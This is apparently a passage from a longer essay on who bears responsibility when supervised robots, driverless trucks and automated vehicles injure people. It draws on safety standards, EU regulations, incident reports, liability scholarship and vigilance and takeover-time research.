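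Some jobs need the power on. A technician who is teaching a robot a new movement has to stand close enough to watch it. She uses a handheld controller that gives her a single point of control, so nobody can start the robot from anywhere else. The controller has an enabling switch with three positions, and the robot moves only while she holds the switch in the middle one. If she lets go or clenches her hand in fright, the robot stops. It also moves slowly in this mode, traditionally at no more than 250 millimetres a second.

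Under the European Union's regulation, an emergency stop must back up other safeguards, not replace them. Releasing the stop button must not restart the machine, only allow someone to restart it. That person must be able to make sure from the controls that nobody is in danger, unless the machine is designed not to start while a person is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning and leave people time to get away.

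### A sensor fault in Alabama

In June 2016, a robot stopped with a sensor fault at Ajin USA, a car-parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old temporary worker, entered the robot's enclosure with three colleagues to clear the fault. The robot restarted and crushed her, and she died of her injuries.

OSHA's investigators faulted the company for letting workers enter without shutting the machinery down and securing its energy sources, for poor guarding, and for failing to provide safety locks. The workers had skipped the lockout procedure, but they couldn't have followed it without those locks. OSHA proposed penalties of about $2.5 million against Ajin and two staffing agencies, and Ajin later pleaded guilty to a federal crime.

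Staffing agencies complicate the view that "the employer" should answer, because a temporary worker has two employers. The agency hires and pays her, while the factory owns the robot and decides how soon the line must restart after a stop. OSHA held both responsible. That is reasonable if each answers for what it controls. The agency mostly controls basic training and whether to send people to that factory at all.

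### What changed in the 2025 robot standards

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation. In February 2025, ISO replaced the 2011 edition of Part 1 (ISO, 2025). The new edition adds cybersecurity requirements and clarifies how reliable a robot's safety functions must be, sorting robots into two classes for that purpose. It also includes a test for the maximum force that robots in the smaller, weaker class can exert.

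The most important change for employers is that ISO has dropped the term "collaborative robot" and now holds that only an application can be collaborative. A light arm that can harmlessly bump into a worker while holding a sponge is dangerous when it holds a knife. An employer therefore can't rely on a label in the manufacturer's brochure, and someone has to assess the tool, the task and the surrounding space.

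Part 2 grew from 72 pages to 223, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. The US counterpart, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, adopts both parts and adds a third for companies that use robots. The Association for Advancing Automation, which publishes the US standard, developed Part 3 because ISO standards don't address user requirements, according to Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard*. Part 3 covers what users must do to keep robot cells safe after installation, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026).

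By ANSI's page counts, Part 3 fills only about 29 of the 403 pages. Employers don't have to follow it, but an OSHA inspector can cite an industry standard as evidence that a hazard was well known.

### The supervisor in the EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will apply to new machines sold in the EU. It is unusual in defining a supervisor, who is the person responsible for supervising "autonomous mobile machinery". That term covers machines that travel and work without constant human input. The Regulation doesn't cover road vehicles, ships, aircraft or weapons.

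Where relevant, such a machine must have a "supervisory function", a remote link that sends the supervisor information and accepts orders from her. She may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. The link must accept these orders only when she can see the machine and its working area, directly or through a camera, and the machine's protective devices are working. It must also alert her to dangerous situations that need her to intervene. The machine must not run if the link is off.

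The machine must also perform its safety functions by itself, even when carrying out a supervisor's order. It needs an enclosed area to work in, sensors that detect people and obstacles, or both if the risk requires it. So if a robot relies on sensors to protect people, and a supervisor orders it to restart while a man is kneeling in front of it, the robot should stay where it is.

Under the regulation, manufacturers must also avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". This fits the order of controls because it treats a supervisor's limited attention as a design problem. A manufacturer can make the restart button work only when the camera is on, but the employer's staffing determines whether the supervisor has time to look at the picture.

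The regulation applies mostly to manufacturers and sellers, so employers' duties still come from national safety law. But a company that builds robots for its own warehouses counts as a manufacturer, and a company that alters a robot can become one if the change creates a new hazard and requires new safeguards.

Manufacturers must also make it possible to record the safety decisions that software makes in machines that learn, and to keep those records for a year. But the records are only for showing a national authority, on request, that the machine complies, so an injured worker's lawyer would need another legal way to obtain them.

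### The AI Act's duties and their new dates

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider that designs a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it, which at work is usually the employer. Article 14 applies to the provider and sets out what an overseer must be able to do. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The employer must also follow the provider's instructions, suspend use if it sees a serious risk, and tell workers and their representatives before it introduces the system.

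Article 26's requirements for authority and support are important because they go beyond training. A half-day course could satisfy a training rule, but an employer would still fall short of Article 26 if the supervisor needed a manager's permission to stop a robot.

These duties have been postponed. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, a German commission on workplace safety standards, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products. It also reports a late and contentious change: the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will appear only in the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, explains that the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI will therefore not apply to machinery directly.

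According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the amending law, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The list of what it must carry over includes the section with Article 14 but omits Article 26.

The AI Act also counts some software for managing workers as high-risk, such as programs that monitor and evaluate their performance. From December 2027, Article 26 will require a warehouse that uses such a program to ensure that the program's overseers have competence, training, authority and support. Oddly, the Act may not oblige the employer to appoint anyone capable of overseeing a robot that could break a worker's leg, although the robot's designer will have to make oversight possible. National safety law partly fills this gap because it already requires employers to train people and organise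 work safely, but it seldom requires that the person at the screen have the authority to stop the machine.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that made these changes, also softened a more general duty. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who worked with AI knew enough about it, but now they have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

### Driverless trucks in Western Australia

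Mines have more experience with large self-driving machines than most workplaces do. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) counts 183 autonomous or partly autonomous fleets that companies had publicly reported up to 2022, 44% of them in Australia. The largest haul trucks weigh several hundred tonnes loaded, so a collision with an ordinary vehicle can easily kill.

A mine typically marks off the area where autonomous trucks operate and controls who goes in. To enter, a driver needs training, a vehicle that the trucks' control system can track, and permission from the area's controller. The controller works in a control room, assigns trucks to routes, and clears people to enter and leave. Mines also use separate roads for light vehicles where they can.

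*Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, 2015) is the state's code of practice. It applies the hierarchy of controls, starting with whether to run autonomous trucks at all in bad weather and whether people can use another road. The trucks should be at least as safe as a fleet with drivers, even if they lose contact with the control system. Workers must be competent in their tasks, and the mine must document how it assessed them. When equipment or working methods change, the mine must retrain and reassess the people affected.

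Courts can use the code, which is not a statute, as evidence of what a mine operator should have known and done. An operator can depart from the code if it shows that another method is at least as safe.

The code lists restarting a truck remotely "without appropriate situational awareness" as a risk. The reporting rules reflect the same concern. A mine must report a truck that starts before the "all clear" or fails to stop on command, but not one that fails to start.

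WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a collision that these precautions should have prevented. On a night shift, a controller directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. A water cart with a driver was coming the other way. The truck, travelling at about 40 km/h, detected the cart too late to avoid it, and the cart's driver had minor injuries.

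The cart had a display that showed the truck's path, but the driver wasn't fully aware of where the truck was going. The regulator found that the mine had inadequate processes for planning roads and assigning them in the control system. That finding is more useful than blaming the driver for not watching his screen, because a signpost or a closed road would have protected every driver on every shift, while a display protects only those who are looking at it.

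A near miss in 2021 shows what can happen without anything like a padlock. According to the DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), two driverless trucks stopped when a communications trailer failed, and the mine sent two workers to drive the trucks away by hand. Staff believed the trucks had lost contact and couldn't resume by themselves, but the control system was only holding them outside a "safety bubble" around nearby vehicles that had lost contact.

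Staff then deactivated the vehicles in the system one by one. When the last one disappeared, the bubble did too, and the trucks resumed their previous orders as the workers were about to climb aboard. Each truck sounded its horn twice and drove forward. One worker got into the cab and took control, and the other jumped clear.

The person who removed the last vehicle had in effect restarted two trucks without knowing it. DMIRS, then the state's mining regulator, found that staff could override safety-critical controls and didn't clearly understand the trucks' different modes. The workers had missed the mode lights, and earlier communication faults may have made them less alert to danger, as false alarms can. A lockout rule would have required each worker to suspend a truck before approaching it and to keep the only means of releasing it.

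Most of the regulator's recommendations concerned procedures, training and clearer signals of when a truck is safe to approach. It also told mines to consider moving stranded trucks by remote control, so that nobody would need to board them. It noted that the trucks hadn't detected a person about to board, but didn't ask for trucks that could. After a partly autonomous bulldozer hit an excavator in New South Wales, the mine went further up the order of controls by installing a system that warns of nearby machines and people and stops automatically, with portable units for staff, according to Safety Solutions' *A semi-autonomous bulldozer hit an excavator*.

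Restarting after a communications failure seems to be a recurring weak point. Australia's Mining Monthly reports that after a driverless truck hit an excavator at the Goonyella mine, Queensland's inspectors told mines to review their procedures for restarting from such failures. The chief inspector said the equipment had no defects, which again leaves the way the mine organised the work as the explanation.

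### Robots outside the fence

ISO 10218 is written for workplaces that are closed to the public and admit only working adults. In Foley Hoag's *Conversations With The Industry* (2026), Jason Fiorillo, chief legal officer of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, argues that traditional safety rules were written for fixed machines in cages. He says the emergency stop, or "big red button", has limits once robots move around a building with less direct supervision.

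Cutting the power makes most wheeled robots safe, but a humanoid robot may fall on the person beside it. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to work as fast as possible "without creating additional risks", so a humanoid may have to sit down before its power is cut. Lockout also needs rethinking, because a battery-powered robot has no switch on the wall to padlock, and a second robot may walk into the space where someone is repairing the first.

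These difficulties affect particular devices more than the order of controls. A fence can't move with a truck, so mines built a boundary out of access rules, vehicle tracking and software. A warehouse can similarly close an aisle to robots whenever a worker enters it. This is harder in a hospital corridor, where the employer can't train everyone who walks past. American workplace-safety law protects employees but not visitors, so an injured visitor would usually have to bring a negligence claim. Britain's 1974 Act also covers other people the business puts at risk.

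Distance is a more serious limit on this view. The Western Australian code doesn't apply to remote operations centres, although mining companies run trucks in the north of the state from Perth, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The regulator told Fully Loaded, a trucking news site, that operators on site and in Perth must be competent, and that verifying local conditions is critical. But an operator in Perth can't tell whether rain has made a road slippery without a sensor reading or a report from a colleague.

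At least both ends of that link are under one state's law. That wouldn't be true if a German warehouse hired a firm in Manila to supervise its robots at night. German inspectors could examine the robots and penalise the warehouse, but they couldn't enter the control room to see how many screens each person was watching. Philippine inspectors could, but their job is to protect the people in that room, not a worker in Germany.

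The warehouse would still owe its workers a safe workplace, so it would need a contract that set staffing levels and training, gave the remote supervisor the right to stop any robot, and let the warehouse check compliance without notice. It should also keep control of restarts on site, so that a worker who goes into an aisle to clear a jam doesn't depend on someone in another country remembering that he is there.

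## The view that designers and manufacturers should answer

On this view, the people who designed the machine should answer first, because blaming the supervisor punishes the person with the least control over the accident. A warehouse can set its supervisors' shifts and contracts, but it can't easily change what they see on their screens. The manufacturer's engineers decided that one button would both silence the alarm and restart the robot. They also decided what makes the robot ask for help, whether the alarm comes with a camera picture, and whether the robot checks its path again before moving. In other machines, designers decide how many seconds a person has to take over.

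Designers can also often prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else. In the earlier calculation, 20 unchecked alarms a night added $360 to a warehouse's expected nightly injury costs. Suppose 500 similar warehouses use the same robots, and the manufacturer could halve that added cost by spending $2 million on software that makes a robot scan its path before restarting. The software would save the warehouses $90,000 a night together and pay for itself in just over three weeks. A single warehouse that commissioned the same software would need about 30 years to recover the money.

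### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Much of the reasoning behind this view comes from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper by a London psychologist about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Her argument has seven main steps:

1. Designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, but designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble.
2. They automate what they can and leave people an arbitrary collection of other tasks, mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
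3. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. It also requires an up-to-date picture of the process, which some operators of manual plants got by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift.
4. A takeover usually comes when something has gone wrong, so the person needs more skill than usual but probably has less.
5. Watching is no easier, because even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens.
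6. Alarms can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail.
7. If a company uses a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, a person can't check those decisions as the computer makes them.

Bainbridge concluded that automation can leave people with a job that only someone still controlling the process could do well. This supports an argument about blame only if people aren't at fault for failing at something almost nobody could do, and if designers could have foreseen the failure. The law of negligence already comes close to the first premise. The second is hard for a manufacturer to deny because her paper was published more than 40 years ago.

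Not every step of the argument applies to the warehouse. The supervisor's problem was too many alarms, not a quiet screen, and she could have recognised a kneeling man if she had looked. Some of Bainbridge's remedies, such as practice on a simulator or a spell of manual control in each shift, are the employer's job. Others are clearly the designer's. Bainbridge wanted machines to shut down automatically where that is simple and cheap, and to respond automatically to failures that develop within seconds. If a reliable automatic response was impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. Her argument is therefore a good defence for many supervisors, but it doesn't always make the designer the only one at fault.

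### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people often blame an accident on whoever was nearest the controls, even if that person had little control. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish, an anthropologist, developed the idea from two well-known accidents and then applied it to driverless cars.

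The first was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level and inferred it from a tank that stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged filters that led to the first fault. A *Los Angeles Times* headline nevertheless blamed the accident "primarily on human error". The presidential commission criticised the control room's design, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

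The second was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot raised the nose until the wings stalled. The nose rose so far that the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. The controls also didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion.

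Elish argues that pilots get blamed partly because of how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so nobody certifies how well the two work together. If they fail to work together, the autopilot can still count as working properly, which leaves only the pilot to blame.

Her example of a driverless car is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Uber's software misclassified the pedestrian, and the company had disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and didn't rule out charges against the safety driver.

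Blame doesn't always fall this way. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months studying the causes before the story became public. This suggests that early publicity is part of the problem, and that courts, which work more slowly, may assign blame better.

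Elish wrote about public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, not about legal liability. She chose accidents that illustrate her idea, so they can't show how often it applies. Her cases are a good reason to examine the design before blaming the person at the controls. But the operators did turn off the pumps, and the pilot did hold the nose up, so the cases don't show that the designer deserves all the blame.

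### The responsibility gap

Bainbridge and Elish both write about machines whose behavior the designers could, in principle, have predicted. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that this isn't true of machines that learn. We hold people responsible for a machine, he reasoned, because they know how it works and can control it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes its own rules, so eventually neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict what it will do. Blaming either of them would then be unjust, and the machine can't bear the blame itself.

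Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He argued that if the programmers had warned that it might choose the wrong targets, it would be unfair to blame them. The commander sent the aircraft, but because it was autonomous, the order didn't determine whom it attacked, and punishing the aircraft would make no sense. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons, because fighting a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

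The gap is a problem for anyone who wants designers to answer. If unpredictability excuses the supervisor, it seems to excuse the engineers too.

One reply is that people who knowingly release an unpredictable machine accept the risk. Someone who keeps a tiger can't predict whom it will bite, but is still responsible for keeping it. This reply works well against Matthias when the general kind of harm is foreseeable, since a manufacturer whose robots learn their own routes knows that one may hit somebody. It is a good argument for compensation and sometimes for blame, but it doesn't make the manufacturer guilty of a crime that requires intent, which is the issue in Sparrow's example. It also doesn't apply to people who had no real choice. The warehouse supervisor didn't choose the robots, and coming to work doesn't mean accepting the risk that they will break someone's leg.

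Responsibility can also be shared. The manufacturer may answer for the button, the warehouse for the faulty sensor and the supervisor for not looking, and one party's fault doesn't cancel another's. This approach suits most real accidents, in which several people made ordinary mistakes. It helps less when everyone took reasonable care and the machine still caused terrible harm. Sharing can also leave each party with so little blame that nobody changes anything, unless the law lets the victim recover the full amount from any one of them.

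Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more ambitious answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions for people to have control over a machine even when nobody is steering it:

- **Tracking:** the machine's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
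- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace what the machine does to at least one person in its design or use who understands its capabilities and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The warehouse robot fails the first condition when it restarts. Everyone involved has a reason not to hit a kneeling man, but once somebody presses the button, the robot restarts whether or not he is there. It may also fail the second condition. The engineers who understood the button may not have known how supervisors would use it at night, and the supervisor, who knew the night shift, may never have learned what the alarm could miss.

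These conditions are most useful before an accident, because a designer can test a machine against them and change it. They also explain why a person at a screen isn't enough. If a company sells a machine that doesn't meet them, the conditions show that the company shouldn't have sold it, which leads back to the first reply, but they don't identify who should pay. Tracking is also hard to apply when people's reasons conflict, as when a warehouse manager wants faster restarts and the workers want slower ones.

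### Europe's new product liability rules

Strict product liability avoids most of this argument, since an injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was at fault. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers software as well as physical goods and applies to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

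Several of its rules closely fit the warehouse case. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use a product, which, under the recitals published by the Council of the European Union, includes a machine user's behaviour "resulting from a lack of concentration". Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer could therefore hardly defend the single button by pointing to a line in the manual about checking the camera first.

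Under Article 13, a manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the injured worker on the grounds that a third party, such as the supervisor, also made a mistake. The recitals also address Matthias's argument, at least on compensation, since a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

Defects also become easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It must also presume one if the product violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The Machinery Regulation's rule against designs that require lengthy concentration may support this second presumption once the regulation applies in January 2027. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

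Under the directive, the worker must still prove a defect, and a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time couldn't have revealed the defect. For a machine that learns, that defence could reopen part of the gap. Robots already in service stay under the 1985 rules, although a software update that substantially changes one can make it count as a new product. A manufacturer that has paid may also be able to recover some of the money from the warehouse under national law. The directive gives the supervisor a richer co-defendant, but the worker can still sue her for negligence.

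Some countries' national laws aren't ready. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs by late summer, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany published its act on 27 October, and A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties such as suppliers. Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), and Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) expects many countries to miss the deadline. A directive doesn't normally bind private companies until national law puts it into effect, so a worker in a late country may have to rely on the old law, read as far as possible in line with the directive, or sue the state for the delay.

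National versions also differ. Eversheds Sutherland report that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test of how difficult proof must be before a court presumes a defect. Britain isn't bound by the directive, but its Law Commission proposed in October that software and AI should count as products. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) gives late 2027 as the date for the Law Commission's final report.

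National law still mostly governs claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers are split over reviving such rules. In Italy, people harmed by an AI system can already benefit from a rebuttable presumption of causation under a decree in force since 30 September, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*.

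Some lawyers think courts need no new rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that product liability covers flawed designs and inadequate instructions, while ordinary negligence covers the mistakes of people driving partly automated cars. This approach works when an accident has one clear cause, but it is less convincing when the design makes the human mistake likely, because each side can then blame the other. Tesla, for example, attributed a fatal Autopilot crash to an inattentive driver.

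### The computer driver

Product liability can be an expensive way to deal with an ordinary road accident. If a driverless taxi runs a red light and hits a cyclist, her lawyer may need experts to find the flaw in its software. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, propose treating the software as a "computer driver", a legal fiction that owes the same duty of care as a human driver. The cyclist would then only have to show that a careful person would have stopped, and the manufacturer would pay.

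*A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) compares the software driving the vehicle with a reasonable driver rather than an average one. Koopman would keep product liability for its more usual role. He and Widen, a law professor, also want state legislatures to pass statutes that treat the software as a driver. In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers, so this would leave liability with the states.

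Widen and Koopman's model statute, described in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (2024), also covers takeovers. A court could not find the human driver at fault during a protected period in the handover. Suppose that period is ten seconds. If the car hits a cyclist six seconds after asking the driver to take over, the driver bears no blame, but if it hits the cyclist after 14 seconds, a court can consider what the driver did. Manufacturers would also need effective driver monitoring, and a person supervising the car would still have to intervene when they would reasonably know to do so. Koopman says that these shared arrangements need special care so that the person doesn't become a moral crumple zone.

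The proposal would simplify cases like the one in which a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. A careful driver wouldn't pass a stopped school bus just because someone on the phone said it was fine, so the manufacturer would presumably be responsible. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman adds that a person who broke school bus rules dozens of times would probably have lost their licence, and he suggests a similar points system for driverless cars. One reader replied that driverless cars might still save many lives overall. Koopman and Widen consider better average safety only one of several requirements, which also include avoiding negligent driving.

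Comparing the machine with a careful human works on roads because everyone knows roughly how a careful driver behaves. A forklift driver might serve as the model for a warehouse robot, but a fleet of 80 delivery drones has no obvious human equivalent. The human standard may also be too low. If a car's sensors could have detected a pedestrian in the dark whom no person could have seen, the computer driver wouldn't be negligent for hitting him, and the victim would have to rely on product liability.

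### Would supervisors take less care?

Critics of this view worry that supervisors who can't be blamed will stop paying attention. If Bainbridge is right about the half-hour limit, the threat of a lawsuit can't keep someone alert through a quiet eight-hour shift. But it could still discourage them from choosing to watch a film or tape down the restart button.

No study has directly tested whether legal liability makes robot supervisors more careful. The closest evidence comes from simulated flights. In 1998, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that telling airline pilots they would have to account for their performance made no clear difference to how often they relied too much on automation. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more, but they may have been more conscientious already. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students made fewer such mistakes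 if they expected to justify their accuracy or overall performance. Accountability may help, but it doesn't require damages, since an employer can review a supervisor's decisions without making her pay for an injury.

Evidence from car insurance is mixed on whether reducing liability makes people less careful. Some American states limit injured people's right to sue other drivers and have each driver's own insurer pay instead. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that these limits increased traffic deaths, while David Loughran of RAND had found no significant effect in 2001. Drivers also risk their own lives, which should keep them careful whatever the law. A supervisor in a control room doesn't face that risk, so removing her liability could have a larger effect on how careful she is.

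Manufacturers can also become careless if they expect supervisors to take the blame. The better rule protects supervisors from liability for lapses that the design made likely, but not for deliberate neglect. Widen and Koopman's proposal comes close because it protects a driver who has just received a takeover request but not one who sees the danger and does nothing.

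## Can a person who watches a machine step in in time?

It is fair to blame a supervisor for an accident only if an attentive person in her place could have prevented it. The four views disagree mainly about how often that is true. If people can watch a quiet screen for hours and still react within seconds, there is a good case for licensing supervisors and holding them responsible. If they can't, licensing them only determines who gets blamed, and more of the responsibility falls on the company that staffed the control room, the commander who counted on somebody stepping in, or the engineers who made a person the last safeguard.

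The supervisor must still be paying attention when the trouble starts and have enough time to respond. Psychologists have mostly studied these two requirements separately.

### Mackworth's clock

In the Second World War, British airborne radar observers hunting German submarines missed more of them the longer they watched, although they were well trained and had good reason to care. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test Mackworth devised. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial, one step a second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and they had to report each skip. Some watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

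After the first 30 minutes, people missed more skips for the rest of the session. Those who took the break recovered completely. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the 1993 book *Workload Transition*, puts the fall in detection at about 10% in the first half-hour, with a slower decline afterwards. Mackworth also found that people improved sharply after a telephone call an hour in urging them to try harder. Telling them to expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display crossed a "danger zone" made no difference.

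Shalev concludes that people cannot sustain performance over long periods, which is a stronger claim than a 10% fall supports. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces results from three laboratories in which people still caught between half and three-quarters of the signals at the end of sessions of up to two hours. A supervisor who catches three faults in four is well worth having, but an operating company's safety plan is bad from the outset if it requires her to catch all of them.

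Later experiments have repeated the decline many times, and hardly anyone disputes it. The dispute is about its cause:

- The watcher may become worse at telling a real fault from a harmless event.
- She may see as well as before but become more reluctant to report what she sees.
- Her mind or eyes may wander, so that for short periods she isn't watching at all.

Researchers separate the first two with a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"). It compares the share of real faults a person reports (hits) with the share of harmless events she reports by mistake (false alarms), after converting both to positions on a bell curve:

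d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Suppose a watcher starts by reporting 84% of faults and 2% of harmless events. Her sensitivity, d′, is 0.99 + 2.05, or about 3.05. An hour later she reports only 69% of faults. If her false alarms have also fallen, to about 0.5%, d′ is still about 3.05, so she can tell faults from harmless events as well as before but has become more cautious about reporting them. With 200 harmless events, that conclusion depends on whether she made four false alarms or one. Klein and Feltmate warn that when false alarms are this rare, growing caution can look like a loss of sensitivity, and so can periods of inattention. They still think it would be wrong to rule out a real loss of sensitivity in every task.

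The best way to redesign the job depends on why the person fails to step in in time. Clearer signals help if she can no longer tell faults apart. If she is reluctant to stop the machine, she needs to know that nobody will punish her for stopping it unnecessarily. A camera that tracks her eyes would help only if she has stopped looking.

It is also unclear how well a clock test predicts behaviour in a control room. In the 1960s, one laboratory found that when people watched three displays at once, the decline began with the first signal. Another used between six and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout. An FAA experiment from 1978 is closer to supervising a fleet. In it, 26 men and 26 women each spent two hours monitoring 16 targets on a simulated radar screen. Ten signals appeared every half-hour, and people took longer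 to notice them as the session went on. The volunteers in these experiments could not hurt anyone by missing a signal, but the same is true of a real supervisor on most shifts.

### When the machine is usually right

Mackworth's volunteers had to find every signal themselves, whereas a supervisor usually has a machine that finds most of the faults and must catch the ones it misses. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) was the first study to measure how this arrangement affects people. Complacency here means checking a machine too little because it has usually been right.

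Forty people flew a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed the same for some people, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people whose routine had constant reliability caught about a third of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about four-fifths for those whose routine kept switching.

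When people had only the same task to do, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. This suggests that people can monitor machines, at least for half an hour at a time. They missed failures when they had other work, as the warehouse supervisor did.

Others have since found complacency in air traffic control and in simulated industrial plants. But in 2000 the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the word. Someone with several things to watch has to divide her time, and she should look less often at one that almost never fails. She will then miss an occasional failure even if she divides her time perfectly. They argued that a missed failure proves complacency only if she looked less often than a sensible person would have. This is close to the test courts use for negligence, and it means that an investigator needs to know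 how often she looked, not just that she missed something.

### How long a takeover takes

The person has to notice trouble, understand it, decide what to do and act. In a car, acting includes getting hands back on the wheel and feet back on the pedals. Researchers usually measure all of this as a single takeover time, from the alert or the first sign of danger until the person brakes, steers or presses a button.

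Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies containing 520 average take-over times. In the results they cite, people who had to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared took 0.87 seconds on average, while people who got a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds. An earlier review of 25 studies found a mean of about three seconds.

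Much of that variation comes from how much time the experimenters allowed. In the earlier review, people who had three seconds to take over took 1.1 seconds on average, and people who had seven took 3.0. So a slow takeover doesn't prove that the person couldn't have been faster. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction between ability and motivation. In court, a defence lawyer therefore can't use the 20-second figure to show how long people need, nor can a claimant's lawyer use the stop-sign figure to show how quickly people can take over in a confusing situation.

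Holding a phone or doing another visual task made people slower to take over. They were faster if the situation was urgent, if they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, or if the alert used sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect. One earlier review concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds, and another suggested that ten seconds is adequate. Both times are longer than most emergencies last, but ten seconds would be a sensible length for the protected period that Widen and Koopman want to give drivers after a takeover request.

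Average response times can mislead. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that some individuals may have taken much longer than the mean, and that collisions come from those outliers. The participants also knew they were in an experiment, which probably made them more alert than someone who has worked many uneventful shifts. The analysis measured how soon people acted, not how well, so a driver who took the wheel after two seconds and swerved into a cyclist would count as fast.

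Almost all of these people sat in a driving simulator with the road in front of them. There are far fewer good figures for remote supervisors. A remote supervisor on call may have to find the right vehicle, open its cameras and work out what happened before she knows as much as a driver in the seat knows at the start. Three seconds is therefore closer to her best possible time than to her average.

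### Stopping from 50 km/h

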